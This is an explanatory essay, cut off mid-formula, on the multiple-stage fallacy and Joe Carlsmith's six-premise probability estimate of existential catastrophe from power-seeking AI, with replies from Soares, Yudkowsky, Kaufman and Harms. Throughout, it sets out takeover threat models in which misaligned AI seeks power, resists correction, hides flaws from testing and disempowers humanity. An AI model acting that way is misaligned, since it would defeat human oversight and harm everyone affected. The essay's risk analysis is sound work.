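# The multiple-stage fallacy and Joe Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

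## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate and the limits he stated

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a long report on the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity. He split the question into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that splitting a claim this way tends to give answers that are too low. Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into stages and multiplying badly chosen probabilities. Carlsmith knew of this objection when he wrote the report, and he listed several weaknesses of his method alongside the result.

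Carlsmith was estimating the risk that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction would qualify, and so could a future in which people survive but have no control over their fate. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable AI with a goal its designers did not intend may have reason to acquire them and to resist correction. As he put it in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a March 2022 talk, a crashed plane stays where it fell, whereas such an AI would work against the people trying to fix the problem.

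### Conditional probability and the chain rule

Carlsmith's arithmetic uses conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true, written P(B|A). The chance that several things all happen is then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This identity is the chain rule, and it holds for any events, however strongly they influence one another.

Suppose a picnic needs dry weather and a friend to bring the food. The chance of dry weather is 70%, and the friend will come with probability 80% if it is dry and 20% if it rains. The chance of a picnic is therefore 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. A planner who forgets that the friend's decision depends on the weather might instead use the friend's overall chance of coming, which is 62%, and underestimate the chance of a picnic as 0.7 × 0.62, or about 43%.

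The case for expecting a picnic is a conjunctive argument because it depends on every premise being true. The case against is disjunctive, since any one of the listed conditions (rain, or an absent friend) is enough to prevent the picnic. The probability of no picnic is the remaining 44%. Both descriptions fit the same facts, and Carlsmith eventually wrote his own argument in both forms.

### The six premises

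The premises concern AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect its plans. An AI is PS-misaligned if it is disposed to seek power in ways its designers did not intend, and PS-aligned otherwise.

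Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies them in order.

| | Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that are PS-aligned in use than PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
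| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% on the first premise is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He did not argue for it in the report, and he invited readers to substitute their own figure. He put 80% on the incentives premise because planning and an understanding of the world seem necessary, or at least very helpful, for much of the work people want AI to do. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do that work instead.

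He found the third premise much harder to judge and gave it a probability of 40%. Developers train a system by searching for one that scores well on some measure. They do not directly choose its objective, so a system can score well while pursuing an objective they did not intend, which makes the premise more likely. But the premise concerns only behaviour in the circumstances a system meets, and developers can restrict both those circumstances and the system's capabilities. Carlsmith also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment, unless the system hid them, and he was unsure how common such deception would be.

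Carlsmith gave the fourth premise 65% because, if the first three hold, somebody is probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to use. He was pessimistic about international coordination and thought the least careful developers would put pressure on the rest. But he also expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a trillion dollars of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina).

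Carlsmith gave 40% to the fifth premise, that such failures would grow until they disempowered all of humanity, which is a much larger event. Escalating failures could provoke recalls, new laws or bans, much as accidents contributed to the decline of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Those responses might also come too late, particularly if AI capabilities were rising very fast. He had not thought much about the sixth premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gave it 95%, leaving 5% for the possibility that the AI systems in charge would create a good future.

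The two premises at 40% lower the result the most. Raising both to 80% and keeping Carlsmith's other estimates would give about 21%.

### The biases he listed

Carlsmith set out three ways in which multiplying conditional probabilities could go wrong. One is that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises as true when they judge a later one. To judge the fifth premise, a forecaster has to picture a world where APS systems exist, developers have deployed PS-misaligned ones, and a trillion dollars of damage has already occurred. Like the picnic planner, a forecaster who pictures something closer to the present will treat the premises as less correlated than they are, which usually lowers the final estimate.

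The result may also depend on how many premises the author uses. If someone never assigns a premise more than 80%, six premises can give at most 26% and ten can give at most 11%. Carlsmith repeated this worry in the 2022 talk, adding that the number of premises can be arbitrary. He did not conclude that fewer premises are always better, since a short list can hide how many separate things the conclusion requires.

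Finally, the conclusion can be true even though a premise is false. The total probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises true) + P(catastrophe, but at least one premise false)

The six premises together guarantee the catastrophe, so the first part is the 5.1% product. The second part cannot be negative, so the product is a lower bound. Carlsmith's examples of the second part include researchers building PS-misaligned APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Someone might also deploy such a system by accident, although it did not look attractive, and systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power too. For all of these he would add "maybe" a percentage point or two, which gives 6% or 7%, and he called the adjustment "especially unprincipled". He left out catastrophes that do not centre on power-seeking by AI, such as those in which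 AI empowers the wrong people.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is a lower bound only if his own six probabilities are taken as given. If he set some of them too high, the real risk could be below 5%, and he gave two reasons for suspecting this. The argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future are generally wrong. The people he discussed the subject with most were also his friends and colleagues, who were far more worried about AI than most people, and he expected them to influence his judgement. He tried to allow for both points in his probabilities, but did not claim to have done so exactly.

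### How far the number moves

When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end figures for all six premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Multiplication easily produces such a range, since six premises at 46% each give 1% and six at 86% each give 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He took this instability as a reason not to put much weight on the figure.

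He then rewrote the argument in an appendix. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he described this as an initial step against the worries about multiple stages, and he acknowledged that it does nothing about conclusions that are true despite a false premise. The shorter version has three premises:

- APS systems become possible and affordable (65%).
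- PS-aligned ones are much harder to build than PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
- Deployed PS-misaligned systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is 4.55%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the original because this version does not assume strong incentives to build APS systems.

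Two "positive" versions are disjunctive, meaning that humanity escapes this catastrophe if any one of the listed conditions holds. The three-premise version gives a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems. If somebody can, there is a 65% chance that aligned systems are not much harder to build than misaligned ones. If they are, there is an 80% chance that the misaligned systems do not cause catastrophe. The total is 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80), or about 95%. The six-premise version also gives about 95%.

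These results are not an independent check on the 5%. Carlsmith wrote that he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, and every number in the positive versions is 100% minus its counterpart in the negative ones. An independent test would need someone who had not seen the six premises to estimate the three. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise did much to reduce bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six. Soares later objected to these versions as well.

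Carlsmith's two estimates are only approximately consistent. The three-premise version drops the requirement of strong incentives, which allows more ways for the catastrophe to happen, so its figure should be at least as high as the six-premise one. It is slightly lower, at 4.55% against 5.1%. The gap is far smaller than the uncertainty he admitted to, but it suggests that he was fitting round numbers to a total he already had.

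### The revision to above 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He gave no reason in the note. In the talk two months earlier, he had given the same higher figure and said that he was more worried about premises two to five in particular, though he had not settled on new numbers for them.

In a May 2023 essay, Carlsmith explained that he had realised fairly soon after publication that 5% was too low. He had put 65% on APS systems existing by 2070, so his estimate implied a risk of a little under 8% if they did exist (5% divided by 65%), and about a 92% chance that humanity would be fine. He expected to be "more than 8% scared" when faced with machines that outstrip people in science, strategy and persuasion.

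Carlsmith's explanation was that distant events feel abstract, so a person can accept a premise intellectually and still not react to it. This closely resembles the failure to imagine earlier premises as true, which he had listed as a possible bias in 2021. He also noted that a consistent forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will later double, yet his had more than doubled soon after he published it. He was prepared to say that he "was just wrong", though perhaps enough worrying evidence had arrived in between to justify the increase.

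Small changes to several premises are enough to produce a revision of this size, even if none would look like a change of mind on its own. If the first and last premises stay at 65% and 95%, raising each of the middle four by a little under a fifth (to roughly 94%, 47%, 77% and 47%) brings the product to 10%. The raised figures are illustrative, not Carlsmith's.

### The 2025 chapter and an unconditional restatement

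Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length, and the shorter version appeared as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. The chapter keeps the six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and gives the revised overall estimate. In the conclusion, which Carlsmith (2023) quoted in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he puts the risk at "greater than 10%" and says powerful AI agents will more likely than not become feasible within his lifetime.

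In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, restates the chapter's six premises as unconditional claims and notes the change in a footnote. The change doesn't affect his argument, because he assigns no probabilities to the premises, and if all six premises are true, they support the same conclusion whether or not each was first phrased as conditional on the others. He thinks the third and fourth premises depend on the idea that AI systems with many different goals would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and he argues against that idea.

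The change matters to a reader who multiplies the unconditional probabilities. The chain rule doesn't apply to them, and their product equals the probability that all six premises are true only in special cases, such as when the premises are independent, which these plainly are not. As an extreme case, suppose that each premise could be true only if all the earlier ones were. On Carlsmith's numbers, the unconditional probability of the fourth premise would then be 13.5% instead of 65%, that of the fifth 5.4% instead of 40%, and so on down the last column of the table. Multiplying that column gives about 1 in 38,000, but the probability that all six premises are true is still 5.1%.

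## What the multiple-stage fallacy is

Yudkowsky described the multiple-stage fallacy in March 2016, using the example of an election forecast that was then failing. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver had given Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the narrowing of the field, delegate accumulation, and an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to 1.6%.

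When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver had given him a 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two, which implied a 25% chance of passing both. Prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied 74%.

### How much the Silver case proves

Trump's success does not by itself show that 2% was a bad forecast, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky accepted that a low starting figure might have been reasonable. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* similarly allows that Trump's support could still have proved short-lived in July 2015, and that he became recognisable as a serious contender between then and January 2016. Giving the last two stages a combined probability of 74%, and leaving the first four at 50% each, raises the original forecast only to 4.6%, which is about three times Silver's product but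 still makes Trump a long shot.

The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence of a mistake, because it concerns the last two stages, assuming Trump had passed the first four. In the extract from his article in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver argued that if Trump got that far, the party would go to extraordinary lengths to stop him, because parties want reliable and electable nominees and Trump seemed to be neither. But Trump's success in the first four stages would be a reason to doubt that the party could stop him.

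Silver later compared Trump's rise to a game played after a major rule change that a team doesn't know about and has to infer during play (Fortune, 2016). The analogy fits the problem well, because a forecaster judging the fifth stage in advance has to infer the new rule merely from supposing that the first four stages went Trump's way.

Some of the gap still reflects information Silver could not have had. By March, bettors knew how large Trump's victories were and which rivals remained, while a forecaster in August had to allow for both narrow and decisive victories. A single election also cannot show how often forecasters make this mistake. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's concession that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", but that covers much more than the multiplication.

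### Updating too little on earlier stages

The chain rule is valid, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer for any number of stages. Splitting one stage into two doesn't change the result if the two new probabilities multiply to the old one. Any error must come from the list of stages or the probabilities assigned to them, and Yudkowsky identified three ways of getting these wrong.

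The mistake he put first is failing to condition on the earlier stages. The picnic planner made this mistake in its crude form. People who know to condition can still make the subtler mistake that Carlsmith listed. When they only suppose that the earlier stages have succeeded, they change their minds much less than they would if they saw it happen.

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a favourable world, each of five stages succeeds with probability 0.9. In an unfavourable one, each succeeds with probability 0.3. A forecaster who does not know which world this is should give the first stage 0.6, the average of the two. Using 0.6 for all five stages gives 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. The correct calculation takes each world separately:

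P(all five succeed) = (0.5 × 0.9⁵) + (0.5 × 0.3⁵) = 29.6%

The first answer is too low because each success is evidence that the world is favourable, which makes the next success more likely.

| Stage | Chance the world is favourable, given earlier successes | Chance this stage succeeds | Correct product so far | Product using 0.6 each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 | 45% | 36% |
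| 3 | 90% | 0.84 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 0.88 | 33.2% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 0.89 | 29.6% | 7.8% |

A forecaster who remembers to condition, but moves each probability only half as far from 0.6 as they should, gets about 16%. Conditioning removes some of the error, but the answer is still little more than half of what it should be.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), an online post with a stated confidence of 75% in its claims, argues that splitting a question into stages produces answers that are systematically too low, mainly because people underestimate how closely the stages are connected. If several stages unexpectedly succeed, the forecaster learns that someone else's picture of the world is more accurate. But they may not know how far to adjust their estimate for the next stage, because they haven't learned what that picture implies about it.

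Conditioning on earlier stages does not always raise the later probabilities. If the Republican Party had fought Trump harder after each victory, every success would have made the next one more difficult, and 50% could have been too high. The final estimate is biased downwards when the stages share causes that help or hinder all of them, as in the two-worlds example. Carlsmith expected this to be the usual case.

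### Other routes and middling probabilities

Another error is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning a majority of delegates outright, and a 30% chance of prevailing at a contested convention if that fails. The candidate's chance of winning is 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.3), or 72%. A forecaster who treats an outright majority as necessary will arrive at 60% at most, even if the estimate for each stage is accurate. Yudkowsky did not think this error played a critical role in Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

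The remaining error is that people tend to choose middling probabilities for every stage. Carlsmith noted that, with his own premises, this makes the final probability lower as the number of stages grows. Yudkowsky wrote that this happens even when the audience chooses the probabilities, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

Yudkowsky divided the market's 74% roughly into a 90% chance that Trump would accumulate enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. He thought both figures would have sounded overconfident without a market price behind them. Dividing the same 74% equally among ten stages would require about 97% for each, and twenty stages would require about 98.5%. People who have read about the dangers of overconfidence may be especially reluctant to go that high. Their caution makes the probability they give each stage too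 low, and multiplying these probabilities can produce an extremely confident prediction that the event will not happen.

A middling probability is a mistake only if the evidence supports a more extreme one. The chance that six fair coins all land heads is 1.6%, the same as Silver's product, and 50% is the right probability for each toss.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was for the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him by listing many things that could go wrong and multiplying the chances of avoiding each. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered the charges one by one.

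He had used conditional probabilities and explained this in a footnote. His probability that the cryonics organisation would go out of business, for instance, assumed that society had not already collapsed. He had deliberately left out other routes to revival. The obvious one was to revive the frozen body itself instead of scanning the brain and running it as a simulation, but he gave that less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals used in freezing are toxic. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and that before building the model he had set a threshold above which he would sign up.

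Kaufman accepted part of the complaint about middling numbers. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this in a later version, but Yudkowsky still regarded the new version as a trick that exploited how people respond to long lists.

He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and absorb what they imply. He had tried to in places, such as when he judged that the cost of running a simulated person was unlikely to be an obstacle because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's text doubted that anyone could do this consistently across roughly 30 estimates. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If both went well, one plausible explanation would be that cryonics had become large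 and successful. In that world somebody would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival, so almost every later estimate would have to change.

Kaufman still thought the method was usually good, and that two examples were not enough to condemn it. He pointed to conversion funnels, in which a business estimates what fraction of people will complete each step on the way to a purchase. He said multiplying these estimates works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can usually measure each step among people who completed the previous one, so it can get the conditional probabilities from data. Nobody has such data for cryonics or for an AI catastrophe. Funnels are therefore good evidence that multiplying the probabilities is useful, but weaker evidence that people can estimate them well without data.

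A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, recalled in the same discussion that its top forecasters used the method all the time. This is one person's recollection, but it counts against Yudkowsky's advice to avoid the method altogether. Yudkowsky said he had never used it himself.

### The name and the opposite error

Several commenters objected to the word "fallacy". One asked whether the mistake was analysing an event in stages at all, or only doing so with the faults Yudkowsky described. His wording leaves this unclear, because he defines the fallacy as listing stages, assigning probabilities, multiplying them and getting a small answer, and a careful forecaster can do all of that correctly. Another commenter worried that the label lets a critic imply that a calculation is wrong without finding an error in it. That is a fair complaint about how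 Yudkowsky treated Kaufman, since he did not identify any faulty number. Anyone who makes the charge should be able to name a probability that is too low or a route that the forecaster left out.

Yudkowsky had previously called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. For example, a story in which a company loses its main customer, misses a loan payment and goes bankrupt can't be more likely than the bare claim that the company will go bankrupt, because the claim is true whenever the story is. But the detailed story can seem more likely.

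Multiplying conditional probabilities is a good remedy for the conjunction fallacy, because it makes people notice how much a detailed story requires. Yudkowsky worried that a sceptic could do this to any event, dividing it into as many requirements as they like and accusing anyone who objects of the conjunction fallacy.

People can also exaggerate a risk by listing separate routes to it and overestimating each one. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 1%, the total risk is 10%, but a forecaster who gives each route 5% will estimate it at 50%.

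### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

A more recent dispute shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone has committed the fallacy. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) with current methods would kill everyone. Adelstein listed five things that could prevent this, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had failed, and put the remaining risk at 2.6%.

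| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated safety methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| A superintelligence is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

Adelstein knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other safeguards. He contrasted his case with Silver's, in which Trump would very likely pass the remaining stages if he passed the first three. Adelstein thought that even if people build misaligned AI and get no warning, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies.

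Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accuses him of all three errors in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but he does not think it is enough to say that you will condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages.

Harms's most specific evidence is that Adelstein counts some reasons for optimism twice. The third row of the table applies only if ordinary training has already failed to make the AI safe. But Adelstein's reasons for expecting success at that point include directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training it in many different environments. Harms argues that these are the same methods that have already failed in this scenario.

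Harms suggests merging the two rows. The chance that both methods fail is 30% of 30%, or 9%, so the merged row would give a 91% chance that one method or another makes the AI safe. Merging doesn't change the result, but it makes Adelstein's confidence easier to see, because two separate estimates of 70% look modest even though together they imply 91%. If Adelstein considered the merged question directly and answered 80%, his total would rise from 2.6% to about 5.8%.

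The complaint about other routes is weaker against the 2.6% figure. Harms mentions the deliberate misuse of AI, but he acknowledges that Adelstein estimates that risk separately, at about 8%. He also suggests that a single rogue system could seize power even if most AIs are safe, that humans could gradually lose control through competition, or that something nobody has thought of could happen. Some of these could belong in the estimate, though Harms does not say how much they would add.

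Adelstein observes that five steps at 80% each have only about a one-in-three chance of all happening. Harms replies that the same arithmetic applies to a successful shutdown, which also requires five things: the AI must be frightening, and people must notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, the chance of all five is about 33%, well below the 60% in the table.

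Harms's objection also applies to this reply. A society that notices the danger and unites against it is probably also more likely to win and to maintain a ban. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the product is 59%, very close to Adelstein's 60%. Harms has shown that Adelstein's figure requires high confidence at every step, but not that such confidence is wrong. If 33% were right, the total risk would be about 4.4%.

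Harms also objects to Adelstein's remark that an "outside view" of each step leaves considerable uncertainty. An outside view judges a claim by how similar claims usually turn out, rather than by the details of the case. Harms imagines applying it to every year of the next century. A 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year may sound reasonable, but over 100 years it implies a 63% chance that everyone dies. Dividing either catastrophe or survival into stages tends to make that outcome look unlikely, so the direction of the error depends on which one the forecaster divides.

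Harms would replace the five stages with two: people may never build superintelligence, and if they do, it may be safe. He thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5%, assuming somebody builds it, is overconfident or uninformed. Adelstein's numbers imply 2.9% on that assumption. In February 2026, Adelstein defended his estimate in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*, where the host also suggested he might have committed the multiple-stage fallacy.

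### The charge against arguments for catastrophe

A fictional dialogue between Doomimir and Simplicia directs the accusation at the pessimists. Doomimir argues that an AI which behaves well while humans can still correct it may behave differently once it is too powerful to correct. He supposes that two dozen things change between the two periods. Developers might anticipate most of them, but he does not believe all of their solutions would work on the first critical attempt.

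Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. She imagines that a claim has a correct probability of 90% and that someone divides it into 24 conditions. If they give each condition 95% and treat the conditions as independent, they will conclude that the claim is only 29% likely. To reach 90%, they would have to give each condition about 99.6%, which few people would feel comfortable doing. She takes this as a clue that the conditions are not independent.

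Her example is software that generates images from text. A sceptic could have listed everything it had to get right, including hands, birds, colours and composition, and concluded that getting them all right was hopeless. The software exists because these problems are related, so a system that learns one well will probably learn many of the others. If good behaviour in AI systems generalises similarly, the 24 conditions could mostly succeed or fail together, and Doomimir's long list would greatly overstate the danger. He dismisses the question as stupid and does not answer it.

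He could have replied that developers did not get image generators right on the first attempt. They could improve the poor early versions over many rounds because a bad image does little harm. Correlation between the conditions raises the chance of meeting them all, but it does not provide a second attempt if the first fails.

Conditioning properly could also make the outlook worse. If developers repeatedly fix problems only after they appear, their record is evidence that they will fail to prevent the next one. A record of preventing problems would suggest the opposite.

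## Soares's objections and Carlsmith's replies

Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021 and published his review that November as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with Carlsmith's replies inserted between the paragraphs. He calls the report clear and well reasoned. He agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks the true figure is far higher. When he put his own probabilities on the three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix, he got 77%.

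| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| PS-aligned ones are much harder to build than PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed PS-misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.55% | 77% |

The two columns describe slightly different things because Soares replaced Carlsmith's definition of an APS system with his own idea of a dangerous AI, one that can reason deeply enough to invent something like lethal nanotechnology. He expected the change to cause few problems, but said it might explain some of the disagreement.

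Soares suspected that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy himself, and he predicted that his numbers for the six-premise version would give a lower total. He chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, a lower total as he had predicted. He concluded that both of his totals were probably too low.

Only about half of that gap comes from splitting premises. The short version has one premise about the consequences of deployment, at 95%. The long version divides it into three, at 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 90%. To stay at 95%, he would have needed about 97.5% for each of the first two, but he was rounding to the nearest 5%. The split lowers his total from 77% to 73%. The rest of the gap is a plain inconsistency, because he gave the difficulty of alignment 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. The long version adds strong incentives as a condition,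 but he was already certain of those, so the condition doesn't explain the difference.

### Reasonable uncertainty and 1 in 2ⁿ

Soares's main argument against the method is that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. An argument with n steps then gets a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. Six steps give 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean (the square root of their product) of 4.4%. Soares worried that Carlsmith's probabilities resulted mostly from this effect.

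Carlsmith's numbers do not follow that pattern. If he had drifted towards 50% on each premise, his three-premise total would be eight times his six-premise total, but the two are almost equal. His average step, again using the geometric mean, is 61% with six premises and 36% with three. The closeness to 4.4% also means little, because Soares's argument implies 1.6% for a six-step estimate and gives no reason to expect a figure midway between the six-step and three-step answers.

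The agreement between Carlsmith's two versions doesn't show that he avoided the fallacy, because he deliberately made them consistent. Soares is right that a long list of premises makes a high overall probability hard to reach. To get 77% from six equally probable premises, each needs a probability of about 96%.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are more conjunctive than others. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction requires several unlikely events, so it is right to multiply their probabilities, and a general rule against long lists would give the wrong answer. He thought the skill lay in dividing an argument into parts that are actually separate. If one factor drives several of the steps, the forecaster should make that factor a premise. In Silver's forecast,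 it might have been whether Trump was a very effective campaigner.

Carlsmith pointed out that even the lottery example involves some correlation. If you won the lottery just before New Year, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction had uncanny foresight, and worry more about the shark.

Carlsmith thought the argument about AI had at least two stages, since AI has to arrive and everyone has to die as a result, and that three was close to the minimum. Reasonable people can be unsure for different reasons about whether AI will arrive by 2070, whether alignment is a serious problem, and whether humanity will fail to solve it. So he rejected the suggestion that he had lengthened the list to lower the probability. He thought the same of the six premises, but that is harder to defend because the fourth and fifth both concern AI systems seizing power and differ mainly in how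 much they seize.

### Causes shared by several premises

Soares thought that Carlsmith's later probabilities should be much more extreme. As in the two-worlds example, if the early stages turn out to be true, that is evidence for the later ones, because it suggests that whoever wrote the list was right about something. Soares wrote that the later probabilities should end up so high that dividing the claim into more stages could not lower the overall probability.

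Carlsmith's probabilities do not rise this way. He gives the fifth premise, permanent disempowerment, only 40%, even assuming a trillion dollars of damage. That figure could still be correct, but Carlsmith told Soares he had been thinking about revising it to reflect a closer link between the two outcomes. Raising it to 70% would increase the combined probability of all six premises from 5.1% to 9.0%, and even 100% would increase it only to 12.8%.

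Carlsmith accepted the general point about shared causes and suggested three to Soares. AI capabilities might advance very fast or in one place, civilisation might be generally incompetent, or Yudkowsky might be "right about stuff in general". But he doubted that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when AI arrives or how well the world responds. A harder technical problem does not make AI come sooner, for example. He thought these premises were more likely to be linked through evidence, because if Yudkowsky has predicted several of them and one comes true, his other predictions become more credible.

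Carlsmith suggested an alternative argument that uses this link directly. Its two premises are that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) arrives by 2070, and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about how likely doom would then be. Soares's figures imply a 90% risk once such systems exist. If the systems have a 65% chance of arriving, someone who puts the total risk at 5% can give Soares at most a 9% chance of being right, even assuming there is no risk if he is wrong. Someone who gives him a 30% chance of being right has to put the total risk at 18% or more.

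Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, discussed shared causes in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*. He considered the usual argument for catastrophe "brittle and conjunctive", because people must be able to build an AI that could cause one, they must decide to build it, and the AI must decide to disempower them. He thought that if a single argument explains several of these steps, people should debate that argument instead. In his view, staged estimates are too low when people are competently trying to achieve the outcome, since their effort and skill affect every stage. This fits Trump's campaign well. Hardly anyone is trying to bring about an AI catastrophe, so this cause could apply only to the later premises, where a capable AI might be working towards one.

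### Routes outside the premises

Soares gave some extra probability to catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. Carlsmith asked which premises he had in mind. Soares mostly meant that somebody might unintentionally deploy a misaligned system that did not look attractive to deploy, and he added a catch-all for weird and surprising exceptions. Carlsmith's report already mentioned accidental deployment. In reply, he added cases where alignment is easy but people get it wrong anyway.

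He did not think such cases could account for close to half of the risk. An AI has to exist and understand the value of power before it can seize power, so nearly every catastrophe of this kind satisfies the first premise. Any of them would also involve enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity, which satisfies the last three. The remaining two premises are strong incentives and difficult alignment, and he thought basically all of the main stories about AI catastrophe included both. In May 2021, in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he had said that he had yet to hear a strong candidate for a scenario outside the premises that might account for more than two-thirds of the risk.

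If the exceptions accounted for half of the risk, the total would be about 10%, and if they accounted for two-thirds, it would be about 15%. Accepting this objection could therefore double or triple Carlsmith's estimate, far more than the percentage point or two he had allowed for. It cannot explain why his estimate differs from Soares's, because Soares reached 77% without counting any exceptions.

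### What survival requires

Carlsmith's appendix also contained "positive" versions, which gave humanity a 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. Soares objected that these only restate the same calculation. Someone who gives a 50% chance to each of n ways of escaping will estimate the chance of survival as (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ, or 98.4% for six ways and 87.5% for three. Carlsmith agreed that the positive versions had a different purpose. They were mainly for readers who consider scepticism a virtue and so give a low probability to any claim.

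Soares wanted Carlsmith to consider an argument in which survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right. As an example, he supposed that humanity will make it to 2070 only if all three of these hold:

- There are at least 20 years to prepare (50%).
- The technical problem of alignment is pretty easy (75%).
- The research culture is competent and conscious of alignment (60%).

The product is a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that the numbers were not his own. He was showing that a person could get a 5% risk from one list and a 77.5% risk from another, and would then have to work out which was wrong. Carlsmith's positive and negative versions could never reveal such a conflict.

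Carlsmith found the example helpful but denied that humanity needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that is not very competent might still solve an easy problem. The full calculation is

P(survival) = P(all three) × P(survival | all three) + P(not all three) × P(survival | not all three)

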